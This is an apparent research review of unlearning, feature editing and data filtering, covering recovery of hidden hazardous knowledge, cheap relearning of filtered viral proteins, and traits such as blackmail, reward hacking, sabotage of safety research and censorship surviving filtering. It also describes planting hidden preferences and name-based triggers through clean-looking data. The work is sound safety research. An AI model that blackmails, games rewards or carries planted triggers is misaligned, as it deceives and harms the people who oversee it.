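The clearest successes involve behaviours, such as repetition, that researchers can show in pairs of examples that differ in little else. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the mathematics of a small Qwen model by editing its weights, after detecting that the model often got stuck in loops. Zhi Wang, Brandon Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, showed that the edit steered the model along one fixed direction. Astra had computed this direction from short artificial texts with and without repetition, which worked substantially better than using Qwen's own answers. The artificial texts probably gave a cleaner contrast, since real answers differ in many other ways.

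Refusal also fits this pattern, because harmful and harmless requests are easy to collect, and a single feature was enough to control refusal in the small Qwen chat model. Removing toxic language has been partly successful, because strong edits can make the model's writing worse.

Broad subjects such as virology need more features, and the best results so far come from editing only when those features are active. Single facts and narrow habits are harder to isolate because they overlap with related facts and broader habits.

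Researchers can't make the pairs for a hidden backdoor until they find the trigger. Scenarios with and without blackmail also differ in their plot, their characters and what the model believes is at stake, so a direction computed from the two could represent any of these differences. None of the experiments here isolated blackmail in a few features.

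## Is the knowledge removed or only hidden?

Developers usually judge an edit by a test score, and a score no better than guessing can come from models in three different states:

- The model lacks the knowledge.
- The model has the knowledge but doesn't express it.
- The model has the knowledge and expresses it elsewhere, but fails on this test format.

Some unlearned models score poorly on multiple-choice tests because they no longer answer with a letter, which is what the marking program looks for. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) gave unreadable answers a score of 25%, the average for guessing, so a model that never wrote a readable letter would have scored the same as one that knew no biology. The paper also measured the probability each model gave to each option and trained probes on its internal activity. For some unlearned models,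 the format of the answers explained the low accuracy.

The table shows what each kind of evidence should look like in the three cases.

| Test | Lacks the knowledge | Has it but doesn't express it | Fails only on the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in a different format | Still fails | Often still fails | Succeeds |
| Compare the probabilities of the possible answers | Close to guessing | The right answer may still come first | The right answer usually comes first |
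| Fine-tune on some of the removed facts, then test on others | Little change | The other facts may return | The score may rise |
| Fine-tune on unrelated text | Little change | Some facts may return | The score may rise |

Recovering the knowledge can show that it was still in the model, as long as the test didn't supply it. Failing to recover it is weaker evidence that it was removed, because a different method might have worked.

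### A model that reads French but doesn't write it

An SAE edit that runs alongside the model doesn't change the model's weights, so the knowledge is still stored in them. It is less clear whether the model can use that knowledge while the edit is in place. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a 2026 study of Google's Gemma 3, tested this by looking for features specific to one language, suppressing them, and measuring how well the model could write, understand and translate that language.

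Ablating a single French feature suppressed the model's French writing but left intact its comprehension of French and its general reasoning, as measured by MMLU. The paper concludes that SAE edits change what a model tends to say without removing its knowledge. It adds that edits to neurons, and even fine-tuning, may work the same way.

For French, at least, the model's knowledge was clearly only hidden. Testing only whether the model could write French would have suggested that it had lost the language. If a developer suppressed dangerous knowledge this way, a user might still get help from the model by asking in another form.

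But a language may be unusually easy to split like this. A model that knows several languages has to choose one for each reply, and a feature could control that choice without storing any vocabulary or grammar. There is no obvious equivalent choice for a fact about a virus. When Farrell and colleagues clamped biology features in smaller Gemma models, the models also got worse at picking the right answer from a list, which is closer to comprehension than to writing. The researchers needed negative clamps for this, while plain ablation was enough for French. The French feature may be closer to the model's output than the biology features are.

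For an unwanted tendency such as swearing, this split between understanding and output can be exactly what a developer wants.

### Methods that change the weights

Fine-tuning changes the weights that store a model's knowledge, so it could in principle remove that knowledge. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested whether it does.

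An ordinary relearning test can't show whether the knowledge was removed or only hidden. In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues point out that some tests give the model so much new information that they teach it the subject again. The researchers also found that results vary considerably between tasks, so success or failure on one task may not apply to others.

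Deeb and Roger avoided the first problem by choosing facts that nobody could work out from one another and dividing them into two groups. They fine-tuned the model on one group, as an attacker could, and tested it on the other. Suppose a model should have forgotten the birthdays of 100 people. Training it on 80 of them gives it no information about the other 20, so if it then gets those 20 right, those birthdays must already have been in the weights.

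This test recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy, which is strong evidence that the knowledge was hidden. None of the unlearning methods tested was an SAE edit. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* also describes trying the test on a case where the researchers already knew the answer. They trained pairs of names and birthdays into one set of layers, then tried to unlearn them by changing only the other layers. The test recovered the birthdays, as it should have. The researchers later updated some results, but their conclusions stayed the same.

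*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* examines the internals of an unlearned model and describes RMU as flooding the residual stream with "junk" whenever the text is hazardous. Removing the junk mostly made the model coherent again and restored a significant part of the hazardous knowledge, but not all of it. RMU therefore seems to work partly by disruption and partly by some deeper change. The knowledge that didn't return may be gone, or it may be recoverable by a different method.

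### Inside models that had unlearned hacking

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap studied a wider range of methods in the second part of their work on neurons. They examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity knowledge in WMDP, and concluded that most of the methods appeared to hide that knowledge. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the detailed figures.

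The researchers scored the test's 1,987 questions in two ways. In the usual one, the model chose A, B, C or D, and some models got only about 25% right. In the other, they removed the letters and compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each answer. Scored this way, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

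Some of this could happen without any knowledge. The questions a model originally got right include lucky guesses, and the wording of a right answer can make it more probable. But when O'Brien and colleagues compared answer probabilities on WMDP's biology questions in *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models scored at about chance. That test covered a different subject and included questions whose answers the models had never known, so it is only a rough guide. It still suggests that a model needs some knowledge to rank the right answer first more than half the time.

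The other nine models have not necessarily lost the knowledge, because an edit that disrupts a model badly enough could also scramble how it ranks the answers.

新智元 describes two broad ways in which the models masked what they knew:

- **A trigger.** Cybersecurity text sets off a disturbance in the model's internal calculations, much as a trigger phrase activates a backdoor. The methods that looked most successful on the lettered questions worked like this.
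- **Suppression near the output.** The right answer seems to form partway through the layers, and later layers push it down. Four methods did this: gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the forget text; NPO and SimNPO, which train it against the answers it should forget; and TAR, which is meant to survive later fine-tuning.

The suppression was crude. Neurons that normally fire on all text became 3 to 50 times more active under these four methods, and some became hundreds of times more active under TAR.

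To test whether the knowledge was removed or only hidden, the researchers partly reversed the changes. In several models, returning a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state put some of the suppressed answers back in first place. For two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, cybersecurity questions shifted the model's activity in one consistent direction. Cancelling that shift raised the share of right answers in first place from 32–47% to 72–84%. A change this small could hardly have taught the models the answers, so this is better evidence of hidden knowledge than an ordinary relearning test.

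Removing a fact from an ordinary model takes a larger intervention. In the first part of the study, 15 of 18 test facts disappeared only after the researchers changed between 44 and 273 neurons. When they interfered with the neurons that helped a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Jorge Luis Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Both were celebrated Latin American writers, so the wrong answer fits the remaining clues. A confident wrong answer like this could easily be mistaken for ignorance.

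All the methods 新智元 names change the model's weights, and none edits SAE features, so the findings can't be applied directly to clamps or guardrails. Refusal Clamp does resemble the trigger mechanism, though, because it detects biology text and then disrupts the model.

### Microsoft's stress test

A user can sometimes recover hidden knowledge without changing the weights. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Some of them work at Microsoft Research, which presented the study in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (November 2026).

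One study first taught a model about all 200 invented authors in TOFU, then made it forget some of them. None of the six methods it tested used SAE features. Two relied on prompts and left the weights unchanged. These two did worse as the number of authors to forget rose from 2 to 20, although their scores on the measures their inventors had used barely changed.

The other four methods were NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, which also rewards the model for giving plausible alternatives to the forgotten answers. On ordinary questions about two forgotten authors, they did well on Forget Quality, which measures how closely a model's behaviour resembles that of one trained only on the remaining authors. A score near 1 is good.

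Another language model then rewrote the questions in eight styles and revised any prompt that failed. This model had never been trained on TOFU, so its prompts were less likely to give the answers away. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the right answer it revealed, and scores above 0.2 counted as successes.

| Method | Forget Quality | Success rate, all eight styles | Success rate, multiple choice |
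|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0% |

The same prompts succeeded 87.5% of the time on the unprotected model, so unlearning had given little protection. Multiple choice had the lowest success rate for every method. This is worrying because developers often use multiple choice to check whether unlearning worked.

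These percentages probably overstate how much the models remembered. One model correctly said that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, but a model that had never read about this author could guess that from the name. The threshold of 0.2 is also low. A person who checked ten replies agreed with the automatic judge on seven. Two of the three errors were plausible but false answers that the judge had counted as successes, and the third was a real disclosure that scored 0.190, just below the threshold.

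The judge's scores correlated strongly with a measure of shared wording (r = 0.924), but this is only weak evidence that the scores are accurate, because a false answer can share most of its words with a true one. The most useful comparison would be to give the same prompts to a model that had never learned about the two authors. If that model was also judged to reveal the answers 60% of the time, most of the apparent leakage would be guesswork.

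MATS, the research programme Deeb took part in, warns in its summary of the 2024 paper that tests using facts learned in fine-tuning may make unlearning look more robust than it is for facts learned in pretraining. TOFU's facts come from fine-tuning, so dangerous knowledge from pretraining could be easier to recover than TOFU's facts, which is another reason to take the results seriously.

Simply translating the questions had much less effect. Gupta and colleagues asked them in seven other languages and found leaks in only 33 of 1,116 replies. German had the highest rate, at 10%, while Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had none. The researchers measured leaks by shared wording, so they could have missed correct answers in other scripts if they compared the replies with English reference answers.

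There is less evidence on whether SAE edits survive recovery attempts. Models with Dynamic SAE Guardrails relearned biology slowly, but Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned them on the test questions themselves. So any recovery could have been new learning, the problem Feng and colleagues describe.

### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Researchers should ask the same questions about filtering, because a filtered model might still work out the missing knowledge from related material or learn it quickly later.

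In October 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several other institutions tested this on protein language models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The models learn by filling in missing letters, much as some language models fill in missing words. Protein models can help design useful proteins, but might also help someone design a more dangerous virus.

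The researchers trained versions of the protein model ESM-2 with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8% of the collection. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11%. They tested the models on filling in missing letters, predicting how mutations affect a protein, and predicting which distant parts of a chain touch when it folds.

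Filtering made every model worse at filling in viral proteins but hardly changed its performance on other proteins. The effect on viral proteins was greater in larger models. The researchers also measured the correlation between each model's ranking of mutations and laboratory results, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For viral proteins, filtering had no significant effect on this correlation in the smaller models, but lowered it by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion.

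The gap grew because the unfiltered models improved faster with size. Between the smallest and largest sizes, their correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196, compared with 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231. Filtering therefore removed about two-thirds of the benefit of greater size on viruses and almost none of it elsewhere.

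The averages combine very different results for different viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the largest model's decline at filling in viral proteins, and were also the family that the unfiltered models predicted best. For the influenza family, filtering lowered the mutation correlation by only 0.018. Either general knowledge of proteins was enough for those predictions, or the unfiltered model had learned little about influenza for filtering to remove.

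### Restoring the loss for $80

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had removed. All the models caught up with their unfiltered counterparts at filling in viral proteins. The table shows how much computation this took for one large group of viral proteins. An exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations. The costs assume $4 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip.

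| Parameters | ExaFLOPs to recover | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Less than 0.04 | Less than $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

The researchers gave the filtered models the missing proteins, so the models' recovery does not show that they already had the knowledge. Other results suggest that they lacked it. When the researchers filtered out only some virus families, the damage was mostly limited to those families, so the models seem to have needed examples from each family to predict its proteins well. It can therefore be easy to add knowledge that a model lacks.

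Fine-tuning a filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory results for non-viral mutations also improved its predictions for viral ones. Its correlation rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. Some of the loss was therefore recoverable without viral data. However, the same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead. The extra training probably made both models better at predicting mutations in general, without teaching the filtered one what it had missed about viruses.

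Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA, but its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. Scale AI and its partners report that harmful knowledge may remain in the model's hidden layers, and that common techniques can recover it. The filtered model might have learned patterns from other organisms that also apply to the missing viruses. But fine-tuning and probing both use new examples, so researchers would need to check how much of the recovered ability came from them.

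### Why the language-model results look better

*Deep Ignorance* found filtering much more durable than other safeguards, while the protein researchers call it "not durable". Yet the attacks in the two studies cost surprisingly similar amounts. The protein researchers estimate that one full fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* took nearly 10 hours on a single H200, a newer Nvidia chip, which would cost about $50. Filtering did very well compared with the other safeguards O'Brien and colleagues tested, but both attack costs are tiny compared with the budget of someone trying to build a weapon.

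The attack cost $50 to run, but fully undoing the filter's effect could cost more, because the filtered language models still showed substantial resistance when the attack ended.

Access to data is probably the more important difference. The protein researchers fine-tuned their models on exactly the families they had removed. Their cost estimate leaves out finding and preparing the data, which is reasonable because most viral protein sequences are public. For language models, O'Brien and colleagues expected suitable text to be the harder thing to get, and the protein researchers acknowledge that their estimate might not apply to other kinds of data.

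The tests also measured different things. The protein models were tested on the same task they trained on, filling in letters, while the language models in *Deep Ignorance* trained on papers but were tested on factual questions. The protein result is closer to that of Glarou and Jaggi, whose filtered language models also caught up quickly when tested on predicting the text of papers.

The two sets of studies also seem to disagree about the effect of model size. In the protein study, larger models needed a larger share of their original training data to recover, whereas Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share. But Rathi and Radford trained their larger models on more text, so the share could have fallen just because the total grew. The protein models were all trained on the same amount of data.

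It is also unclear whether the largest protein model needed more data than the next largest. Each token takes 4.1 times as much computation at 3 billion parameters as at 650 million. Dividing the larger model's 14–24 exaFLOPs by 4.1 gives 3.4–5.9, which includes the smaller model's range of 4.1–4.6, so the extra computation might come entirely from the computation per token. The researchers also trained each model only once, and the trend could change if losses improve more slowly at the largest sizes. The effect of filtering was still growing when training stopped, so a longer run might have widened the gap.

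### The missing comparison

No known published experiment has used the same relearning test to compare SAE editing with data filtering on the same model and subject. Farrell and colleagues compared SAE edits with RMU, and Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, but neither study compared SAE edits with filtering.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues' feature-based edits resisted relearning somewhat better than earlier methods, and Rathi and Radford's token filtering resisted it much better than RMU. Even with RMU as a common reference point, these results can't establish how much more durable filtering is, because the two studies measured resistance in different units and tested different tasks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased familiar concepts from a finished model, while Rathi and Radford kept medical knowledge out of models they trained from scratch.

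Researchers could run the comparison on the filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues have published. They could train an SAE on the unfiltered model, use its features to edit that model's weights, and then fine-tune the edited and filtered models on the same biology papers. Leaving some facts out of the fine-tuning data, as Deeb and Roger did, would help show whether each model was recovering knowledge it already had or learning the subject for the first time.

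## Why some behaviours survive data filtering

Filtering works only if developers can identify the examples that teach a behaviour. They can reasonably expect to do this for expert virology, which a model can hardly learn from text on unrelated subjects. They often can't for tendencies such as blackmail or doubting the date, which a model may still learn after they have deleted every example they could find.

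### Three habits in Gemini

Josh Engels and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated why some behaviours survive data filtering in June 2026. Filtering the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data often had surprisingly little effect, even though their team's findings in *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* had made it look like the right data to filter.

Engels and Nanda studied three habits of Gemini 3 Flash, using another language model to grade its replies.

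| Habit | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | Tell the model again and again that it is wrong | Average intensity of emotion, from 0 to 10 |
| Date confusion | Ask for summaries of documents dated 2026 (800 prompts) | Share of replies that doubt the year is 2026 |
| Blackmail | Put the model in a contrived scenario with an opportunity for blackmail | Share of replies that use it |

To find out where the habits came from, researchers took 10,000 random prompts from the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data for Olmo 3, a model without these habits. They trained four copies of the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on these prompts, each with a different set of answers. One set was Olmo's original data, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three. Because the prompts were identical, any difference between the trained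 models had to come from the answers.

Blackmail and date confusion persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the teacher, but not when the answers came from Olmo's data, Kimi or GLM. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed from Gemini's to Olmo's, whichever model wrote the answers. Something specific to Gemini's SFT prompts, or to Gemini's answers to them, probably encourages it.

The students did not simply copy their teachers. They doubted the date less often than their teachers did, but blackmailed more often.

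### Replacing answers and deleting them

Engels and Nanda next looked for the answers that caused the unwanted behaviours. They suspected that date confusion came from the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and blackmail from the 540 prompts where an answer involved roleplay. For each group of prompts, they trained new models on different combinations of answers.

| Answers to the chosen prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Result |
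|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | The habit appears |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | The habit disappears |
| None, because the researchers deleted the prompts | Gemini's | The habit hardly changes |

Deleting between 5% and 10% of the data had almost no effect on the habit, even though that part was enough to produce the habit and replacing its answers was enough to remove it. The production and replacement results, in the first two rows, would normally suggest that this part of the data was the cause.

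The remaining training data may explain this. If a developer deletes the 540 roleplay prompts, the model has no examples of how to play a role, but it still has 9,460 other answers by Gemini, and it may play roles as the writer of those answers would. If the developer instead replaces the 540 answers with a different writer's, the model can learn from those and doesn't have to infer how to play a role from the rest of the data. Engels and Nanda describe neighbouring behaviour as leaking in when they remove the direct examples, though they don't know exactly how this happens.

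Blackmail was also easier to transfer than date confusion. When the researchers mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, while blackmail seemed to need fewer Gemini answers. Blackmail increased even when they used Gemini's answers to only 89 prompts, less than 1% of the data, where one of the models had refused a request. The researchers think Gemini blackmails because it tends to role-play, so any data that teaches a student model to play along also makes it more likely to blackmail. A filter that looked for threats and blackmail would miss such data.

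### Which explanations the experiments weaken

Engels and Nanda started with seven possible explanations for why filtering failed. Their experiments gave evidence against several of them, at least for blackmail and date confusion.

| Explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the habit slip past the filter, and the model learns a stronger form from them | Still possible |
| The teacher passes on the trait through unrelated data (subliminal learning) | Unlikely, because teacher and student started from different weights |
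| The SFT data teaches the model that it is Gemini, so it behaves as pretraining text describes Gemini | Unlikely in its simple form, because the three habits behaved differently |
| The model infers from the SFT answers what kind of assistant it should be, and the habit fits that character | Still possible, with mild support from the smooth rise in date confusion |
| The SFT prompts leave the right behaviour unclear, so the model falls back on pretraining | Unlikely for these two habits, but possible for negative emotion |
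| Some prompts make the model generalise strangely, whatever the answers | Unlikely for these two habits, because different answers to the same prompts gave different results |
| Pretraining has already fixed the habit | Unlikely for these two habits, because changing the teacher removed them |

The two leading explanations have different implications for filtering. If the behaviour survives because the filter misses mild examples, a more sensitive filter should eventually work. If it survives because the model infers a whole character from the teacher's answers, almost any of those answers could be evidence for that character, and a developer would have to remove nearly all of them. A mixture of the two is also possible.

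### The same failure in open models

Engels and Nanda used internal Google models, so outsiders can't repeat their exact experiment. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) reproduced much of it with models that anyone can download. In each test, a teacher model with an unwanted trait answered about 20,000 of Olmo's SFT prompts, and a student model from a different family trained on the answers.

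Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express despair when users keep telling it that it is wrong. A small Qwen model picked up a weaker form of this behaviour, scoring an average of 0.68 out of 10, even after Conmy filtered its training data to remove every answer with a trace of negative emotion. Conmy then combined the results of several filtering passes, which removed 1,988 answers instead of 1,011. Nearly all the additional answers were borderline cases, and the score fell only to 0.63, which is within the variation between training runs. This is evidence that a more sensitive filter would not solve the problem, though it covers only one trait.

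The student might have learned that it was Gemma and then behaved as it expected Gemma to behave. Conmy checked this by removing all answers that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names. The new student no longer identified itself as Gemma, but its answers were just as gloomy.

For blackmail, the teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed almost every time in the scenario Conmy used. The student, a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model, initially blackmailed about 5% of the time.

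| Training data | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Roleplay prompts deleted (844 of 20,000) | 26.2% |
| Answers to roleplay prompts replaced with a Qwen model's | 8.7% |

The replacement teacher blackmailed in only 2% of cases, so even replacing the answers did not fully remove the trait. However, the trait did not transfer to two smaller students. One seemed too weak to follow the scenario, but the other engaged with it and still didn't blackmail, so a developer can't assume that every student will inherit every trait.

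Conmy's third test concerned political censorship. When asked about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, the Qwen teacher denied about 44% of the documented facts. A small Llama model trained on its answers denied about 35%, compared with 1% before training. A filter for sensitive Chinese topics flagged only four of the 20,000 prompts, so it could hardly help. Conmy instead added 660 questions about China with honest answers from another model, which cut the Llama model's denial rate to about 5%. Using Qwen's answers to the same questions instead raised the rate to 48%. Later experiments suggest that general political content may have carried some of the censorship, so the remaining data was perhaps more closely related to it than it seemed.

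### Habits that belong to being an assistant

Some behaviours survive filtering because the model already has them before supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Rosser and Lee tried to filter seven behaviours out of a small version of Olmo 3's SFT, including using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument, leaning liberal in politics and telling users that their feelings are valid.

The researchers scored all 25,000 training examples for how much each seemed to encourage a behaviour. They tried a language model as judge, a probe, and methods based on the model's activity and gradients. They then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples and retrained the model. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random.

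Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", so removing the top 10% of examples could easily have removed every one of them, but the model used such phrases as often as before. Deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold type either.

Rosser and Lee then trained the model only on programming problems. It still developed all seven behaviours except refusal, though some were weaker. Olmo had already been trained on conversations with assistants at an intermediate stage, so SFT may simply have prompted it to act like an assistant, including the habits it associates with that role. When the researchers started from an earlier version without this intermediate training, filtering worked somewhat better.

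Refusal was the exception. Filtering reduced it, training on programming problems alone didn't produce it, and adding the removed examples back restored it. Olmo seems to have learned refusal from particular SFT examples. These experiments used 1% of the SFT data and trained only a small set of added parameters, so training the whole model on all the data could give different results.

### Subliminal learning

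A trait can even pass from one model to another through data unrelated to it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. The researchers called this subliminal learning. The student can also pick up more than a single word. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a student trained on numbers from a cat-loving teacher may answer, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

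The effect normally requires a teacher and student that started from the same weights. A simplified calculation shows why. Let θ be the shared starting weights, and suppose the teacher acquires its trait through a small change δ. On any prompt, this changes the teacher's output by about Jδ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its first small step is

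step = η Jᵀ J δ

where η is the learning rate and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply the step by δ, entry by entry, and add the results:

δ · step = η ‖Jδ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher and usually moves a little closer, whatever the prompt is about. If the student starts from different weights, its J differs from the teacher's and the guarantee no longer holds.

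In the owl experiment, the teacher's trait came from an instruction rather than a change in its weights. Such an instruction seems to act on the teacher much like a steering vector, and training on the teacher's outputs puts a similar vector into the student.

Filtering by meaning can't stop subliminal learning, because the numbers in the training data don't mean anything. But rewording the prompts or mixing data from several teacher models mostly prevents it. Subliminal learning also can't easily explain Conmy's results, since those teachers and students came from different model families.

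### Data that looks clean

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe a deliberate version of the problem that does spread between model families. They hid a preference, such as a fondness for the United Kingdom, in ordinary-looking training answers. The preference survived all 11 defences they applied to the data, including having another model rewrite every answer. Auditing the trained model sometimes revealed that something was wrong.

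Conmy doubts that the filter removed every trace of the subject from the answers. A filter might remove "London" but leave mentions of rain and fish and chips, from which a model could still pick up a British theme. If so, the experiment is an extreme case of mild examples slipping past a filter, and it may not need a more mysterious explanation.

*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026), a follow-up using the same data, reports that its method, GradDiff, can identify the planted trait without being told what to look for. The researchers had a clean set of answers to compare with the altered ones. Developers whose model accidentally picks up a habit from a teacher model rarely have a matching clean dataset, but they might be able to make one by having a different model answer the same prompts, as Engels and Nanda did.

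Checking each part of a dataset separately can also miss harmful effects that two harmless parts have only in combination. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

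A simple model of learning may explain this. Let t be how strongly the student links German with the task of listing numbers, and g how strongly it links German with the name. The 5,000 lists only require that

t + g = 1

The student can satisfy this with t = 1 and g = 0, which associates German with number lists and has no effect in conversation. The ordinary lists involve the same task without German, so they require t = 0. That leaves only g = 1, which makes the name trigger German.

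A developer who tested the 5,000 lists alone would conclude that they were safe. Clarke and colleagues also found the effect with old-fashioned bird names that no teacher model had written, so it isn't limited to subliminal learning. However, it needs a feature, such as a name, that marks one part of the data and is absent from the other.

### Cheating that leaves a trace

An experiment at Anthropic in late 2025 shows the same difficulty with a more serious behaviour. Researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks where it could earn the reward by cheating (called reward hacking), for example by ending a program before the tests had run. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in other settings, and sometimes tried to sabotage AI safety research.

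The researchers removed the episodes in which the model cheated and trained on the honest ones, but the misalignment persisted. The honest episodes may still have contained traces of the character of the model that produced them, just as Gemini's ordinary answers seem to contain traces of its tendency to blackmail.

Inoculation prompting, which in this case meant telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, worked much better. The model still cheated but was far less likely to misbehave elsewhere. However, this method can leave misalignment that doesn't show up under ordinary prompts. Clarke and colleagues trained a Qwen model on examples of cheating under a prompt that asked for it. When they mixed in normal examples under an ordinary prompt, misaligned answers under the cheating prompt rose from 6.7% to 15.7%. Under the ordinary prompt, the rate stayed about the same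 as in the untrained model.

### Emergent misalignment

The reward-hacking model is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour causes broad misbehaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in early 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. The training data expressed no such views, so a filter for hostile opinions would have removed nothing.

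Filtering can still work if it targets the narrow data that causes the unwanted behaviour. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, then used several methods to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method of choosing | Risky examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| Gradients | 1,751 | 12.15% |
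| Internal activity | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language model as judge | 163 | 0% |

The number of bad examples left after filtering doesn't fully determine how misaligned the model becomes. Choosing which examples to remove by internal activity left more bad ones than choosing by gradients, but produced only half as much misalignment, perhaps because it removed the more influential ones. The judge's success also shows that the methods Rosser and Lee used on Olmo can find the cause of a behaviour when that cause is a distinct half of the data, though the same methods failed on most of Olmo's habits.

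### The feature behind a bad character

If filtering fails because a model learns a whole character, that character might be easier to find inside the model than in the data. OpenAI tested this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues.

"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to compare GPT-4o's internal features on the same prompts before and after harmful fine-tuning. The researchers picked out the features whose activity had risen most. A rise alone doesn't show that a feature causes misalignment, so they then steered the model with each of these features and measured how its behaviour changed. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, normally fired on quotations from morally questionable characters.

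Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers, although nobody had trained it on bad data. Suppressing the feature in the misaligned models made such answers less common. The same feature was involved after different kinds of harmful training, including training on bad advice about several subjects. In Conmy's tests, by comparison, each trait required a separate search for the right prompts.

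This result is the best evidence that editing a feature can succeed where filtering for the visible behaviour would fail. Finding the feature with the SAE didn't require knowing which training examples were responsible, though it did require a version of the model from before the harmful training and prompts that brought out the behaviour. Other features also contributed to the misalignment.

The researchers also found a remedy that doesn't involve internal features. They fine-tuned the insecure-code model on secure code, and 120 examples reduced its measured misalignment to zero. The harmful training seems to have changed which character the model adopted without destroying the good one, which would explain why so few examples switched it back. Conmy's 660 honest answers about China had a similar effect on a narrower behaviour.

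Nobody has shown that editing features also removes the habits Gemini inherits from its teacher. Engels and Nanda changed only the training data. Emergent misalignment is broad and differs sharply from the model's normal behaviour, which should make its feature easy to find. Date confusion is narrower, and switching off a feature for doubting the date might also make a model worse at noticing forged documents. If developers find a suitable direction, they could also use it during fine-tuning, as in the work on persona vectors and concept ablation.

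### Text about good and bad AI

During pretraining, models also learn what to expect of AI systems from novels, news and research papers about machines that deceive people. *Alignment Pretraining* tested filtering out such text and adding text about well-behaved AI systems, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. Adding text about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, and adding text about well-behaved AI reduced such choices far more than filtering alone did.

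This fits the results from SFT. A model that has seen little text about AI misbehaviour still needs examples of how an AI would act, which filtering alone doesn't provide. Documents about good behaviour can supply them, much as replacement answers showed Gemini how to handle roleplay. However, the two kinds of experiment measure different things, because the pretrained models answered questions about what they would do, while Gemini and Conmy's students acted in a simulated scenario.

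Later training also weakens the effect. According to Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, post-training removes most, but not all, of the influence of text about misaligned AI. A developer that already trains its models carefully on good behaviour may therefore gain less from changing the pretraining data than these results suggest.

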